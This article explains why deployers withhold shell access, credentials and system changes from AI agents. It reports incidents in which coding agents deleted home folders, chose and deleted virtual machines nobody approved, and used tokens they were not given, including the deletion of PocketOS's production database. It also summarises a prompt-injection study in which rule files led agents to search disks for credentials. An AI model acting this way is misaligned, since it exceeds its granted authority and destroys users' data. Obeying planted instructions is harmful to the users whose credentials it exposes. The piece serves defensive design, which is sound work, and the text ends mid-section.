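# Withholding shell access, credentials and system changes from newly deployed AI agents

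## What an agent is allowed to do, and the three powers withheld first

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, which are functions it can call to read a file, search the web, send a message or run a command. It receives a goal, chooses an action, and uses the result to choose the next one. During initial deployment, the first period in which an agent acts for real users or on real systems, developers and organisations often withhold three powers: running operating-system commands, using passwords and keys, and changing how a system is set up. Some products withhold only part of this. At launch, for example, the agent in OpenAI's browser ChatGPT Atlas could not run code in the browser or install extensions, but it could work on sites where the user had signed in. Developers can withhold these powers because a computer does not automatically do what a model writes.

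### How a model's output becomes an action

A language model only produces output. *How tool use works*, a page of Anthropic's developer documentation, says the model "never runs anything on its own". The developer describes the available tools and the inputs each one takes. To use a tool, the model outputs a structured request with the tool's name and inputs. The harness, the software that connects the model to its instructions, tools and execution environment, then passes the request on or refuses it. If the harness passes it on, the environment (such as a laptop, a rented server or a browser) carries it out, and the harness adds the result to the text the model reads next.

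Then the cycle starts again. In *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) define agentic computing by this loop of repeated tool calls. OpenAI's coding agent Codex can go through dozens of rounds on a single request before the model gives its final message, according to ByteByteGo's *How OpenAI Codex Works*.

Where a tool runs affects who can refuse a request to use it. Anthropic separates client tools, which run in the developer's own application, from server tools, which run on Anthropic's machines. With a client tool, the developer's code receives every request and can block any of them. OpenAI describes the same arrangement for its shell tool, where the model can only propose a command and a separate program, the orchestrator, has to execute it.

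*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) calls this step the tool invocation moment and argues that permission should be decided there, for each action, rather than through a broad grant of trust at the start. It counts harmless-looking reads as invocations, as well as writes, because reading private data also needs someone's permission.

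Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix a bug that makes an online shop calculate the wrong tax on refunds. The job might run like this.

| What the model requests | What the environment does | Power involved |
|---|---|---|
| Read the refund code and its tests | Returns the text of the files | None of the three |
| Rewrite four lines | Saves the file in a working copy | None of the three |
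| Run the test suite | Starts programs on the machine | Shell access |
| Install a library that the tests need | Adds software to the machine | System change, usually through the shell |
| Send the fix to the team's shared repository | Contacts the hosting service under the developer's account | Credential |
| Switch off the rule that a colleague must review the fix | Alters a repository setting | System change, through a credential |

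An agent with none of the three powers can still do the work in the first two rows. It can find the fault and leave an edited file for the developer to test and send. But the restriction makes the agent less useful from the first day, because it cannot find out whether its fix works, and much of the value of a loop lies in correcting a failed first attempt.

### The three powers

Shell access is the power to run operating-system commands, either directly or through code that the agent writes. (A shell is the program that accepts such commands as typed text.) An agent uses this power directly when it types the command that launches a test suite, for example. Some tools allow more than others. OpenAI notes that its existing code interpreter executes only Python, while the shell tool can also run Go or Java programs or start a server. Even a tool that is labelled "run the tests" and accepts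 no typed commands gives an agent shell access if the agent can edit the test files, because tests are programs and the agent then decides what the tool will execute.

A credential is a password, key, token or signed-in session that lets its holder act on a service. For example, the agent sends its fix to the repository using an access token, a string that software presents in place of a password. A browser in which the user has already signed in is a borderline case, since the agent may never see a password or key. The session still counts as a credential because the browser attaches proof of the earlier sign-in to each request, so the service treats the agent's clicks as the user's.

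An agent can also hold a valid token and still lack the delegated authority for a given request, as Surapani and colleagues point out. Authentication establishes who is calling, while authorization determines whether policy permits the particular action. The developer who asked for a tax fix did not ask for a change to the review rules, though the same token may give the agent access to both.

A system change is a change to settings, installed software, permissions or infrastructure that outlasts the task. Installing a library on the developer's laptop is a system change, but running the same command in a temporary container that disappears when the job ends is not. A repository file that controls how the build servers handle new code is harder to classify. An edit to it does nothing while it stays in a working copy, but once someone merges it, it changes how every later build runs. Whether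 the agent has made a system change therefore depends on what other machines do with the file, so a rule about "editing files" is not enough to identify system changes.

### Least privilege and fail-safe defaults

The reasoning behind these restrictions is older than language models. Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, set out eight design principles for computers that many people share. One of these, least privilege, is that every program and every user should have only the access the job requires. Saltzer and Schroeder argued for it mainly because it limits the damage from accidents and errors. They also noted that when somebody misuses a privilege, investigators have to examine only the programs that held it.

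Under fail-safe defaults, access begins at nothing, and designers have to justify each permission rather than each prohibition. Saltzer and Schroeder defended this by comparing how the two approaches fail. A mistake in granting permissions tends to block something legitimate, which people notice quickly, while a mistake in setting prohibitions tends to let something through, which normal use may never reveal. If the deployer forgets to grant the coding agent the test tool, for example, the agent stalls and the developer complains, but if the deployer forgets to block the review setting, everything appears to work.

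The two men thought their principles were most useful as warnings of where a design might go wrong, not as absolute rules. Agents show why least privilege is hard to apply as an absolute rule. An ordinary phone app does a fixed set of things, so its developer can list the permissions it needs and an analyst can check the list against the code. An agent has only a request in everyday language. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of an agent told to post a comment on GitLab issue 745 saying that the work is finished (GitLab is a service for hosting code). Least privilege here means access to that one page, permission to write in its comment box, and nothing else in GitLab or in the user's browser session. Nobody could have written that policy before the user typed the request. If the user next asks for a summary of the issue, the correct policy changes, and by then the agent has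 read text from strangers that could distort any attempt to work out the new one. Wiping the agent's context before each new policy is secure, but it discards what the agent has learned.

*LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) proposes a partial solution that uses two kinds of agent. A long-lived agent keeps the user's profile, and a temporary agent handles each task with only the data that the task needs, then ceases to exist. Any extra right granted for one action ends with that action. The framework is conceptual, and it still depends on some component judging correctly what a task needs.

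Withholding whole categories of power is a much cruder approximation. It stops a coding agent from running the tests it needs, and it leaves a browser agent with access to an entire signed-in session when its task is to post one comment. But a deployer can apply it before knowing what users will ask for.

### The confused deputy

Least privilege limits how much authority a program has, but it does not determine whose authority the program is using at a given moment. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an accident that resulted from this gap at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, the program that turned users' code into something the machine could run, had permission to write in its own directory so that it could keep usage statistics there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the company's billing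 file, which was in the same directory. The operating system confirmed that the compiler had permission to write there and let it overwrite the billing records.

The user had no right to write to that file, but the compiler did, and it used that right on the user's behalf. Hardy could find no faulty line of code. The program was correct when its programmers wrote it and became wrong only when somebody granted the extra permission. He concluded that the compiler drew authority from both its own licence and the user's command, and had no way to specify which one it was using. He favoured replacing file names with capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and carry the right to write to it. Users could then pass the compiler only references they already held.

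### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text, placed in material an agent reads, that makes the agent follow an outsider's instructions. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes ranked lists of software risks, uses the term more broadly. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) reports that OWASP's definition covers any input, including a legitimate user's, that changes the model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend. The narrower meaning is the one that matters for authority, because the instructions come from someone the user never authorised to direct the agent.

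The attack works because the model receives instructions and information in the same form. Zhang and colleagues compare this with an old weakness of computers, which store programs and data in one memory, so data can end up running as a program. Developers cannot forbid models to take instructions from what they read, because agents learn to use tools from the tools' documentation. An agent asked to summarise issue 745 may also sensibly summarise another issue that 745 depends on. Christodorescu and colleagues distinguish this from an attack by where the new instruction came from and how far it changes the task. Web browsers handle a similar problem with scripts from other sites by using known addresses and strict isolation. For agents, the origin of an instruction is hard to establish, and isolation is at best probabilistic.

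The report describing the refund bug might have come from a member of the public. The agent reads it while holding the developer's token. If the report contains hidden instructions and the model follows them, the hosting service receives a request with a valid token and grants it, much as Tymshare's operating system granted the compiler's request. The agent has then used the developer's authority for a stranger's purpose, which makes it a confused deputy. Surapani and colleagues therefore classify prompt injection as a way around authorization. They also observe that an agent can act on an email inbox and outsiders can use the same inbox to write to the agent.

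The agent is in one respect more exposed than the compiler, because Tymshare's user could choose only a file name, whereas a stranger can use text to request anything the agent's tools can do. Hardy's remedy also does not fully carry over, because a harness can detect that the model is trying to send code but cannot reliably trace the request to the sentence that prompted it. Training the model to ignore such text reduces the risk but does not eliminate it. Christodorescu and colleagues note that if a model acting as gatekeeper refuses 99 per cent of improper requests, attackers can look for the 1 per cent it lets through.

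It is less clear how often this happens outside laboratories. OWASP's 2026 list ranks prompt injection first based on practitioners' judgement, but Infosecurity Magazine reports that OWASP acknowledges it would fall outside the top ten if ranked by recorded incidents alone. OWASP says this is because teams work hard to stop injection, so fewer clean cases reach public databases. That is plausible, but the incident count can't confirm it, because a shortage of attackers would produce the same low number. OWASP advises assuming that the model will eventually follow the wrong instruction and limiting what it can do when that happens.

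### Excessive agency

The case for withholding powers does not depend on attackers at all. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* covers damaging actions that follow from unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated model output, whatever made the model go wrong. A confused model and a deceived one can delete the same files. The entry traces the vulnerability to three causes:

- **Excessive functionality:** the agent has tools, or functions within a tool, that its job does not require. A deployer wants an agent to read documents and picks a ready-made tool that can also delete them.
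- **Excessive permissions:** the tool reaches other systems with more access than it needs. A tool meant to read a database connects under an account that can also alter and erase records.
- **Excessive autonomy:** a high-impact action goes ahead without independent verification or approval, such as a deletion that the user never confirms.

OWASP applies all three to an assistant that summarises a person's email. A malicious message causes the assistant to search the inbox for sensitive information and forward it to the attacker. A tool that can only read mail, a sign-in with read-only scope, or a rule that the user must press "send" would each be enough to prevent this. A limit on how many messages the assistant can send would only reduce the damage.

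The three powers fit this scheme loosely. A shell is the standard example of excessive functionality. OWASP advises against giving an agent a shell just to write a file, because the shell can also run any other command, and recommends a tool that only writes files. A credential that grants too much access is a problem of excessive permissions. System changes often go wrong because the agent has too much autonomy, although it also needs a function and a permission to make them.

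Excessive agency rose from sixth place to third in the 2026 list. In the announcement of that edition (OWASP, 2026), Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity, a supporter of the project, called it the risk on which expert opinion and incident data agree most clearly. His company has an interest in the subject, but the contrast with prompt injection is informative. The recorded failures are more direct evidence for limiting what agents can do than for any particular theory of why they misbehave.

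### Absent, denied, or subject to approval

"The agent cannot send code to the repository" can describe three arrangements. In one, the harness has no tool for sending code, so the model may write the correct command, but nothing runs it. This restriction holds only while no other tool can be used to send code, and OWASP warns of tools that developers tried, replaced and forgot to remove.

In another arrangement, the agent has the tool, but something outside the model blocks the request. The harness may have a rule against it, or the hosting service may reject it because the agent's token is read-only. The model can keep sending requests, so the block works only if the rule covers every form the request can take. This is why OWASP recommends that the receiving system check each request against policy instead of leaving the decision to the model.

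Alternatively, the agent may be allowed to send code only after a person agrees. The harness pauses, shows an approval prompt and waits for an answer. This protection depends on how attentive the person answering is, so approval reduces the blast radius (the harm an agent can still do with every enforced control in place) less dependably than withholding the tool does.

An instruction telling the agent not to send code is not one of these arrangements. The agent still has a working tool and a valid token, so a persuasive bug report may be enough to get it to send code.

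## Running commands: why a shell includes most other powers

Removing an agent's tool for sending code achieves little if the agent still has a shell, because it can send the code by running a command. The same is true of tools that delete files, search a disk or download a web page. A deployer who grants shell access as if it were just another tool can therefore restore abilities they meant to withhold.

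### A tool with no fixed list of effects

Suppose a company gives its customer-service agent a tool named "search tickets". The model supplies a search phrase, and the tool returns the matching support tickets. The tool could still return a ticket that the employee using the agent has no right to read, or the agent could call it so often that the database slows down. But the company can list these failures before launch, because the tool's code determines what happens and the model only supplies the phrase.

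A shell takes text and runs it as commands to the computer. An agent with a shell can start any installed program and feed one program's output into another. It can read, alter or delete files and open connections to other machines. If no installed program does what the agent wants, the agent can write one and run it. Nobody can list in advance everything an agent could do with a shell, because some of the programs it could run have not been written yet.

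What an agent can do with a shell depends on the account and machine it runs on. Commands normally run with the permissions of the account that started the agent, so an agent under a restricted account cannot alter other users' files. An agent on a machine without a network connection cannot send anything out. These limits are loose on a developer's own laptop. Docker, which sells isolated environments for software, blames them for the accidents described in its series *Coding Agent Horror Stories*. As @IT's Japanese summary, *AIが「ホームディレクトリ全削除」 重要データ消失で相次ぐ悲劇*, puts it, the agent can do whatever the developer can do for as long as the session lasts.

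The text of a command also doesn't reliably show what it will do. Before running a command, the shell replaces certain abbreviations in it. A tilde stands for the user's home folder, which holds personal documents and settings, and a variable's name stands for its current value. The same command can therefore delete a scrap folder in one session and somebody's photographs in another. A harness can check a ticket search against a rule about search phrases, but to judge a shell command it has to predict the result from files, links and variables that the command does not show. Lists of permitted commands have the same problem.

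Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an undo function. According to its official documentation, as cited in Türkiye Gazetesi's *Yapay zeka ajanı 48 bin dosyayı sildi*, the function can reverse changes the agent makes with its own file-editing tools, but not deletions, moves or copies it makes through Bash, a common shell. The harness can save the old version of a file before an edit because the editing tool specifies the file, but an arbitrary command doesn't provide a reliable list of files to save.

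### Tests, packages and files that run later

An agent can also execute code that neither it nor the user has read. The agent fixing the refund bug had to run the test suite and install a library. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents*, which draws on the company's own attacks on working agents, treats these harmless-looking requests as equivalent to running any command once an attacker can influence what is run or installed.

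Tests are programs too, and colleagues, outside contributors and the agent may all have written some of them. A person who approves the command "run the tests" without reading the test files is approving code they haven't seen.

Installing a package copies other people's code onto the machine. Some of that code can run during the installation, before the project has used the library. A package may also bring in other packages it depends on, so a request for one library can execute code from several sources. NVIDIA points out that an automated reviewer judging whether a request looks normal for a coding job will tend to accept package installations, because coding agents install packages all the time.

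Removing the command line does not always prevent execution either. If an agent can write files where the computer looks for programs or startup instructions, someone else's next action may run what it wrote. NVIDIA therefore recommends that the operating system confine an agent's writes to a folder from which nothing runs. That suits an agent that writes reports, but a coding agent's output is meant to run eventually.

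### When the agent makes the mistake

In September 2026 a developer reported on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. The developer had asked for a series of repairs to software that analyses historical stock-options data. According to TechRadar's *I broke something*, the instructions were to copy the relevant files, repair and test the copies, and leave the originals alone.

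Ten of the eleven repair jobs went smoothly. The last was to replace an old test copy of the project, which contained 614 junctions. A junction is a Windows folder that looks ordinary but points to another location, and these pointed to the live files. When the agent cleared out the old copy, the deletion followed the junctions into the live project. It removed about 55,550 files, of which only about 7,300 were meant to be deleted. The losses included the project's local Git store, which held earlier versions of the files. Git could still list thousands of file names but could not recover their contents.

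All of this comes from the developer's post, which is no longer online. The first report, TechRadar's *Do not let programs run commands on your machine*, says in its headline that Claude Code "allegedly" deleted the files, and the coverage includes no confirmation from Anthropic. The account is detailed and the mechanism is plausible, but the exact figures rest on one person's word. Many Reddit users blamed the developer for having no remote backup, which would have made the loss easy to repair but would not have prevented the deletion. If the account is right, the agent deleted a folder it was supposed to delete, and because of the links, this removed much more than the folder appeared to contain. The agent did not deliberately ignore the instruction about the originals.

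The evidence that OpenAI's Codex deleted users' home folders is better, because the company admitted it. TechFinitive's *Should you hand control of your computer to ChatGPT Work?* quotes Thibault Sottiaux, OpenAI's engineering lead for Codex, as saying that the model made "an honest mistake" and deleted the home folder. In the full statement, which Willison (2026) reproduced on his blog on 16 July, Sottiaux said that OpenAI had investigated "a handful of reports" about the model GPT-5.6, and that the deletions most commonly happened when users had turned on full access and were running Codex without a sandbox or its automated reviewer. The model tried to change $HOME, the variable that holds the location of the user's home folder, to point to a temporary folder, and mistakenly deleted the real home folder.

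TechFinitive presents this as a problem on Macs, but the statement as Willison gives it does not mention a type of computer or name the people affected. it-daily's *Directory Change Triggered Failure* links it to two public complaints. The investor Matt Shumer wrote that the system had deleted almost all the files on his Mac, and the developer Bruno Lemos wrote that it had deleted his entire production database, the one his live service used. A mistake about the home folder could explain Shumer's loss but does not obviously explain Lemos's, so Lemos's complaint rests on his own account.

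Sottiaux said such deletions happen "extremely rarely", according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Acknowledges GPT-5.6 May Accidentally Delete Files, Calls It 'Honest Mistake'*, but his statement didn't include the number of sessions, so a failure rate can't be calculated from the handful of reports. OpenAI later changed Codex to verify the target of a deletion command before running it, according to Renascence's *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That Deleted User Files Without Consent* (2026), which cites another outlet's report. This check addresses the right fault because it examines the command's target and not only its wording. It is likely to be less reliable when a program written by the agent deletes the files.

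Earlier accidents with Claude Code had similar causes. Docker describes a user who asked for a routine clean-up in December 2025 and got a deletion command that listed three project folders and then the user's home folder. The losses included family photographs and the Mac's stored passwords, without which Claude Code could no longer connect to its own service. A month earlier, in a case included in @IT's summary, the agent tried to remove a folder that it had accidentally named with a single tilde. The shell treats a tilde as an abbreviation for the home folder, so the command deleted the home folder instead.

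A harness can hold a command back before the shell runs it, so Docker overstates the case when it concludes that nothing stands between the model's judgement and the shell's execution. But a check based on a command's wording can miss the danger. @IT also mentions a report from October 2025 in which the user had left Claude Code's permission checks on, and the checks failed to detect that the shell would expand the command into a destructive one.

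Even a test of deletion safeguards can go wrong in this way. In August 2026 the developer Sebastien Guillemot asked Claude for a script that would give each of his agents its own temporary folder and clean up afterwards. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* reports that the test correctly identified the home folder as a dangerous target, but the test's cleanup step reused the same variable name and deleted the folder. Guillemot recovered most of the data from Git, session logs and other sources. Anthropic's harness had automatically switched to an older model partway through. Tom's Hardware suspects that this contributed, but the article does not test whether the newer model would have avoided the mistake.

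In all these cases the agent deleted something other than what it meant to, but an agent can also deliberately run a command that the user has not authorized. eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* describes an internal OpenAI case in which a user approved the removal of three named virtual machines, which are computers simulated in software. The agent could not find them, so it chose three others without asking, stopped their active processes and force-deleted coding workspaces. Unsaved work may have been lost. OpenAI called serious failures uncommon, but found GPT-5.6 slightly less reliable than GPT-5.5 at leaving protected user data alone.

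OpenAI had published an explanation two weeks before the model's release. According to the passage quoted by Сизов (2026) in *Нова флагманська модель OpenAI самостійно видаляє файли*, the model tends to assume an action is allowed unless the user has explicitly and unambiguously forbidden it. This is the reverse of Saltzer and Schroeder's fail-safe default. Instructions to be especially persistent make the behaviour worse, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access*.

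Removing shell access might not have saved the virtual machines. With only a tool for deleting virtual machines, the agent could have made the same mistake if the tool accepted any machine's name. Preventing this would have required limiting the tool to the three names the user approved, which is easier to do for a single function than for a command line.

### When an outsider steers the agent

An outsider can sometimes reach the shell without misleading the model. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in March that researchers had found such a weakness in Codex. Someone with access to a repository could compromise other users of the same project by hiding commands in the name of a branch, a separate line of work within the repository. The software around the model inserted the name into a shell command without making it safe, so the shell executed part of the name. OpenAI fixed this with stricter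 input checks, better escaping (marking text so that the shell treats it as plain text) and tighter limits on tokens.

Programmers have known about this kind of fault, and how to fix it, for decades. Prompt injection has no equally clean fix, because the model reads the outsider's text and then writes a well-formed command of its own.

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Your AI, My Shell*, measured how often this happens with two coding products, Cursor and GitHub Copilot. They added an unwanted instruction to rule files, which developers download to tell a coding agent what conventions to follow. Their testing framework, AIShellJack, then opened a real project in the product, asked the agent to reorganise the code according to the rules, and recorded every command the agent ran.

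Liu and colleagues based these 314 instructions on an open collection of tests that organisations use to check their security monitoring. The instructions covered 70 techniques from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. The full study comprised 2,826 runs. The results below are from one TypeScript project, on which the team compared products and models.

| Product | Model | Successful attacks, out of 314 |
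|---|---|---|
| Cursor | Chosen automatically | 83.4% |
| Cursor | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.9% or 76.8% |
| Cursor | Claude 4 Sonnet | 69.1% |
| GitHub Copilot | Claude 4 Sonnet | 52.2% |
| GitHub Copilot | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41.1% |

Liu and colleagues give both figures for Cursor with Gemini, and the lower one matches their breakdown of outcomes. On either figure, Gemini was far easier to hijack in Cursor than in Copilot, so the software around a model can matter as much as the model itself. When Cursor was set to choose the model automatically, it ran the attacker's commands in 66.9 to 84.1 per cent of cases across five projects in different languages.

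An attack counted as successful if the agent ran a command that matched the attacker's aim, even if it did not complete the attack. Two of the researchers checked a random sample of 339 runs by hand and found that the agent had completed 89.6 per cent of the successful attacks. If that share held for Cursor's highest figure in the table, it would have completed about 75 per cent of attacks.

Many of the planted instructions only described a goal, and the agent worked out the commands. In one run Cursor searched the whole disk for cloud credentials, then narrowed the search to the home folders and listed the contents of the relevant one. A hijacked agent with a shell can adapt an attack to a machine the attacker has never seen, whereas an attacker who controls only a ticket search can do no more than search tickets. Averaged over the five projects, 91.1 per cent of attempts to explore the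 system succeeded, as did 68.2 per cent of those aimed at credentials. Attempts to send data out succeeded least often, at 55.6 per cent, although only nine of the 314 instructions tested this.

The wording of the attack made a large difference. In a smaller trial with 20 instructions, between 15 and 19 attacks succeeded each time as the user's request varied, but changing how the attacker presented the instruction produced anything from 19 successes to none. The models were therefore not obeying everything they read. The high rates describe a wording that worked well. This is reasonable to measure, since an attacker can also try several versions and keep the best, but it does not show how often an agent would obey typical malicious text.

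Several features of the test probably raised the rates. The researchers had set both products to run commands without asking anyone, and had left Copilot's list of forbidden commands empty. A rule file is also an unusually favourable place to hide an instruction, because the agent is supposed to follow what it says. The experiment did not test bug reports or web pages, which have less authority. The projects were small, with at most about 10,000 lines of code, and the team ran each test only once. With 314 attacks per setting, chance alone would shift a rate by roughly five percentage points either way, which is too little to explain the gap between Cursor and Copilot. Other features probably lowered the rates. The planted instructions were in plain language without elaborate disguise, and a three-minute limit cut some runs short.

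Liu and colleagues anticipated the objection about approval prompts, so in a further test they told the agents to put the unwanted commands into the project's source code. Of 314 attempts, 277 (88 per cent) produced a file that contained them. The researchers argue that a developer who later ran the program in the ordinary way would execute the commands without seeing a terminal approval prompt. The result shows that approving terminal commands is not enough by itself. The success rate against careful developers could be lower than 88 per cent, because the test counted files written, and a developer who read the changes before running the program might notice the commands.

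These figures also describe models from mid-2025. *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* (2026), a later article from the same project, repeats the findings for Cursor's automatic mode, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so it is not evidence about newer models. It calls the problem a fundamental flaw in the design of coding agents because attacks worked across products and models. That supports the claim, but success rates ranged from 41 to 83 per cent, which shows that design choices can also reduce the problem considerably. NVIDIA's testers recommend recent models because they are harder to manipulate, but still found that nearly all could be subverted with enough time and expertise. They do not give a success rate to compare with the 2025 results.

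### What an agent loses without a shell

Developers have a good reason to accept some of this risk. NVIDIA explains that many harnesses include a shell because it handles a wide range of routine tasks without a separate tool for each. To handle the refund bug without a shell, a team would have to give the agent separate tools to search the code, build the program, run the tests and install libraries. Each tool would offer only the options its author had thought of. Whenever the project adopted a new program, the agent could not use it until someone wrote another tool or extended an old one.

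Frequent use of the shell is some evidence of its value. Liu and colleagues found that Cursor in automatic mode ran at least one command in 75 to 89 per cent of runs, depending on the project. Agents created folders and searched for files much more often than the planted instructions called for. But those instructions asked for commands, so the share is probably higher than it would be in ordinary work. An agent may also use a shell for something that a narrow tool could do just as well. A fair test would give the same model the same tasks, once with a shell and once with narrow tools, and count the tasks it finished and the hours people spent maintaining the tools. NVIDIA advises builders to avoid command-line tools wherever possible, but offers no such measurement.

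Restricting an agent too tightly can also make users less safe. In *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum, one user reported that about 240 GB had disappeared from a drive. The user had turned on full access because sandboxed Codex could not create files without running Python scripts. Nobody has verified the account, and we can't tell from one case how common this is. But it shows how a restriction that obstructs ordinary work can lead someone to remove all the restrictions.

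The case for a shell is strongest when the agent's job is to write programs. Such an agent has to run its own code anyway, so replacing the shell with a "run the tests" tool would make the agent less flexible and remove much less of the risk than it seems to. Isolating the place where the code runs would reduce the risk more. The customer-service agent can search tickets and draft replies without writing or starting a program, so a shell would add a great deal of risk and very little that the job requires.

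## Credentials: acting with someone else's authority

The customer-service agent does not need a shell, but it does need a credential, because the ticket service restricts customers' records to identified callers. Almost any agent that acts on an online service needs one too. Without credentials, an agent can work only on local files and public pages. Most deployers therefore grant some credentials and withhold others, and problems often start with a credential that nobody meant to grant.

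### How an agent comes to hold a credential

A user can paste a key into the chat, or a developer can write one into the agent's standing instructions. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) describes how the key then becomes part of the text the model reads, and how copies can end up in the conversation history, the logs, the agent's long-term memory, the code it writes and the error messages it produces. Most of these systems are designed to store and retrieve text, so deleting the original message does not remove the copies.

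An agent can also inherit credentials. A program that a developer starts from a terminal normally receives the developer's environment variables, named values that often include keys for other services. The American Bazaar reports that Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, took a token for the messaging service Slack from its environment during tests and used the token on systems the testers had not meant the model to access.

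Other credentials sit in configuration files, old scripts and the saved logins of command-line programs. In another of those tests, the model used a GitHub access token that was not its own. An agent with a shell can search a whole disk for credentials, but an agent with only a file-reading tool can also find them if it looks in the right place.

Stray credentials are common. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) counts 28.6 million new secrets in code that people published on GitHub during 2025, 34 per cent more than the year before. GitGuardian sells tools that detect leaked secrets, and a detected string may no longer work. The count covers only public code, so it is weak evidence of what is on a particular developer's laptop. GitGuardian found secrets twice as often in changes written with AI help, but this doesn't show that the AI caused the leaks, because people who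 rely on AI assistants may be less experienced.

An agent that borrows a signed-in browser session never sees the user's password, so it can't copy it into a log. But the session usually lets the agent do everything the user can do on the site, whereas a key made for one program can be limited to narrow permissions. An agent that opens a webmail page to find one message can usually also delete all the others.

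### Lasting keys and short-lived tokens

Many keys are bearer credentials, which a service accepts from anyone who presents them. The damage a bearer credential can do depends mainly on its scope (what it permits) and its lifetime. The two extremes might look like this for the agent fixing the refund bug.

| | Lasting key for the whole account | Short-lived token for this task |
|---|---|---|
| Where it works | Every repository the developer can reach | The shop's repository |
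| What it permits | Reading, writing, deleting and changing settings | Reading the code and submitting a proposed fix |
| When it stops working | When somebody cancels it | After an hour |
| What a thief can do with a copy | Use it from any computer until somebody notices | Submit code to one repository for what is left of the hour |

A service can reduce the last risk further by tying the token to one machine or program, so that a copy is useless elsewhere. *Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) lists this among eight requirements for agents that pass work to other agents. It also requires that each agent can narrow the authority it passes on but never widen it. The paper's standard is that an agent should be unable to exceed the authority it was given, even if an attacker fully controls its output.

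Some designs limit each token to a single action. In *Insuring Every Action* (2026), the model holds no credentials and can only propose an action. A separate executor carries out the action if it receives a token containing a fingerprint of that exact action and an expiry time. The token also records the state of the data behind the decision, so it stops working if the data change. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) proposes that users issue short-lived tokens themselves, with the signing keys kept out of the text the model reads.

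Ordinary services often limit access much more crudely. Ankur Datta (2026), in *Railway's security incident*, explains that a connection string for his company's database product, Prisma Postgres, lets its holder read and write the entire database. Customers cannot restrict it to certain tables or make it read-only. Creating a new string does not disable the old one, so a leaked string keeps working if the customer only creates a replacement.

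People are also slow to cancel keys. GitGuardian retested credentials it had confirmed as valid in 2022, and more than 64 per cent still worked in January 2026.

Stopping an agent does not end the harm from a key it has leaked, because the service that issued the key will keep accepting it from whoever has a copy. A breach at Railway, a company that hosts other companies' applications, shows the harm stolen keys can do, although outside attackers took them, not a customer's agent. In October 2026 the attackers decrypted stored settings, many of them keys, from up to 1.85 per cent of customer workspaces, or about 100,000. According to iTnews' *App hoster Railway attackers ran up US$740,000 on stolen AI keys*, they used stolen keys to run up an estimated US$740,000 in charges with AI providers.

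Railway evicted the attackers on 21 October and cancelled every user session and token it had issued, according to *Incident Report*, its account of the breach (Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues, 2026). But it could not cancel keys that other companies had issued. It had to ask the AI providers to revoke them, as Datta notes.

### The PocketOS deletion

Giving a credential a narrow scope and a short lifetime limits what a caller can do with it. But the service checks only that the credential is valid and covers the action, not whether anyone wanted that particular request. Dantuluri and Sundi describe the confused deputy this way: "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended." They have an attacker in mind, but an authorized agent can also make unintended requests without one.

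PocketOS makes software that car-rental firms use for bookings, payments and customer records. It hosted its data with Railway. On 24 April 2026 a coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted its production database. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, which the founder, Jer Crane, posted on X the next day, is the fullest account.

Crane writes that the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for trying out changes. When it found that two credentials did not match, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a Railway volume, a unit of storage. This required authority over Railway, so the agent searched for a token and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created that token to add and remove web addresses for PocketOS's services. The agent used it in a single request to Railway's API, the interface through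 which programs give the service instructions. The deletion took nine seconds. The volume held production data, and Railway kept the volume's backups in the same place, so they were deleted too. The newest backup Crane could find was three months old.

Railway's response, Mahmoud Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirms part of this account. The deletion request arrived with a valid token that covered the whole account, and Railway's API carried it out as it would have carried out one from a deployment script. Railway's own records could show both facts. But the details about the staging task, the mismatch, the unrelated file and the nine seconds concern events on Crane's side or come from his post, and the press coverage mostly repeats him.

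#### The agent's explanation

Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, and published its answer as a confession. The agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, had not checked, and had broken every principle in its instructions. Crane treats this as testimony, but a language model asked to explain a disaster will produce an explanation that fits the question and the session record, whether or not it describes what led to the original command. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* warns readers to be careful with the details because some come from the chatbot.

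Parts of the text can still be useful. For example, the session log could show whether the agent opened Railway's documentation before sending the request, though not that it "guessed". The text also quotes a rule against destructive Git commands, which covers a storage volume only by analogy and did not literally forbid what the agent did. Crane says the project also had its own safety rules.

Anthropic had documented similar behaviour before the model's release. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 4.6 Found a Gym API Flaw*, the company wrote in its system card, its published report on the model, that Opus 4.6 could be "overly agentic" and take risky actions without asking first. The system card and the tests in which the model used other people's tokens make Crane's account more believable. The system card is also better evidence than the confession, because Anthropic recorded the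 tendency before anyone at PocketOS had a reason to look for it.

#### Whether a narrower token would have helped

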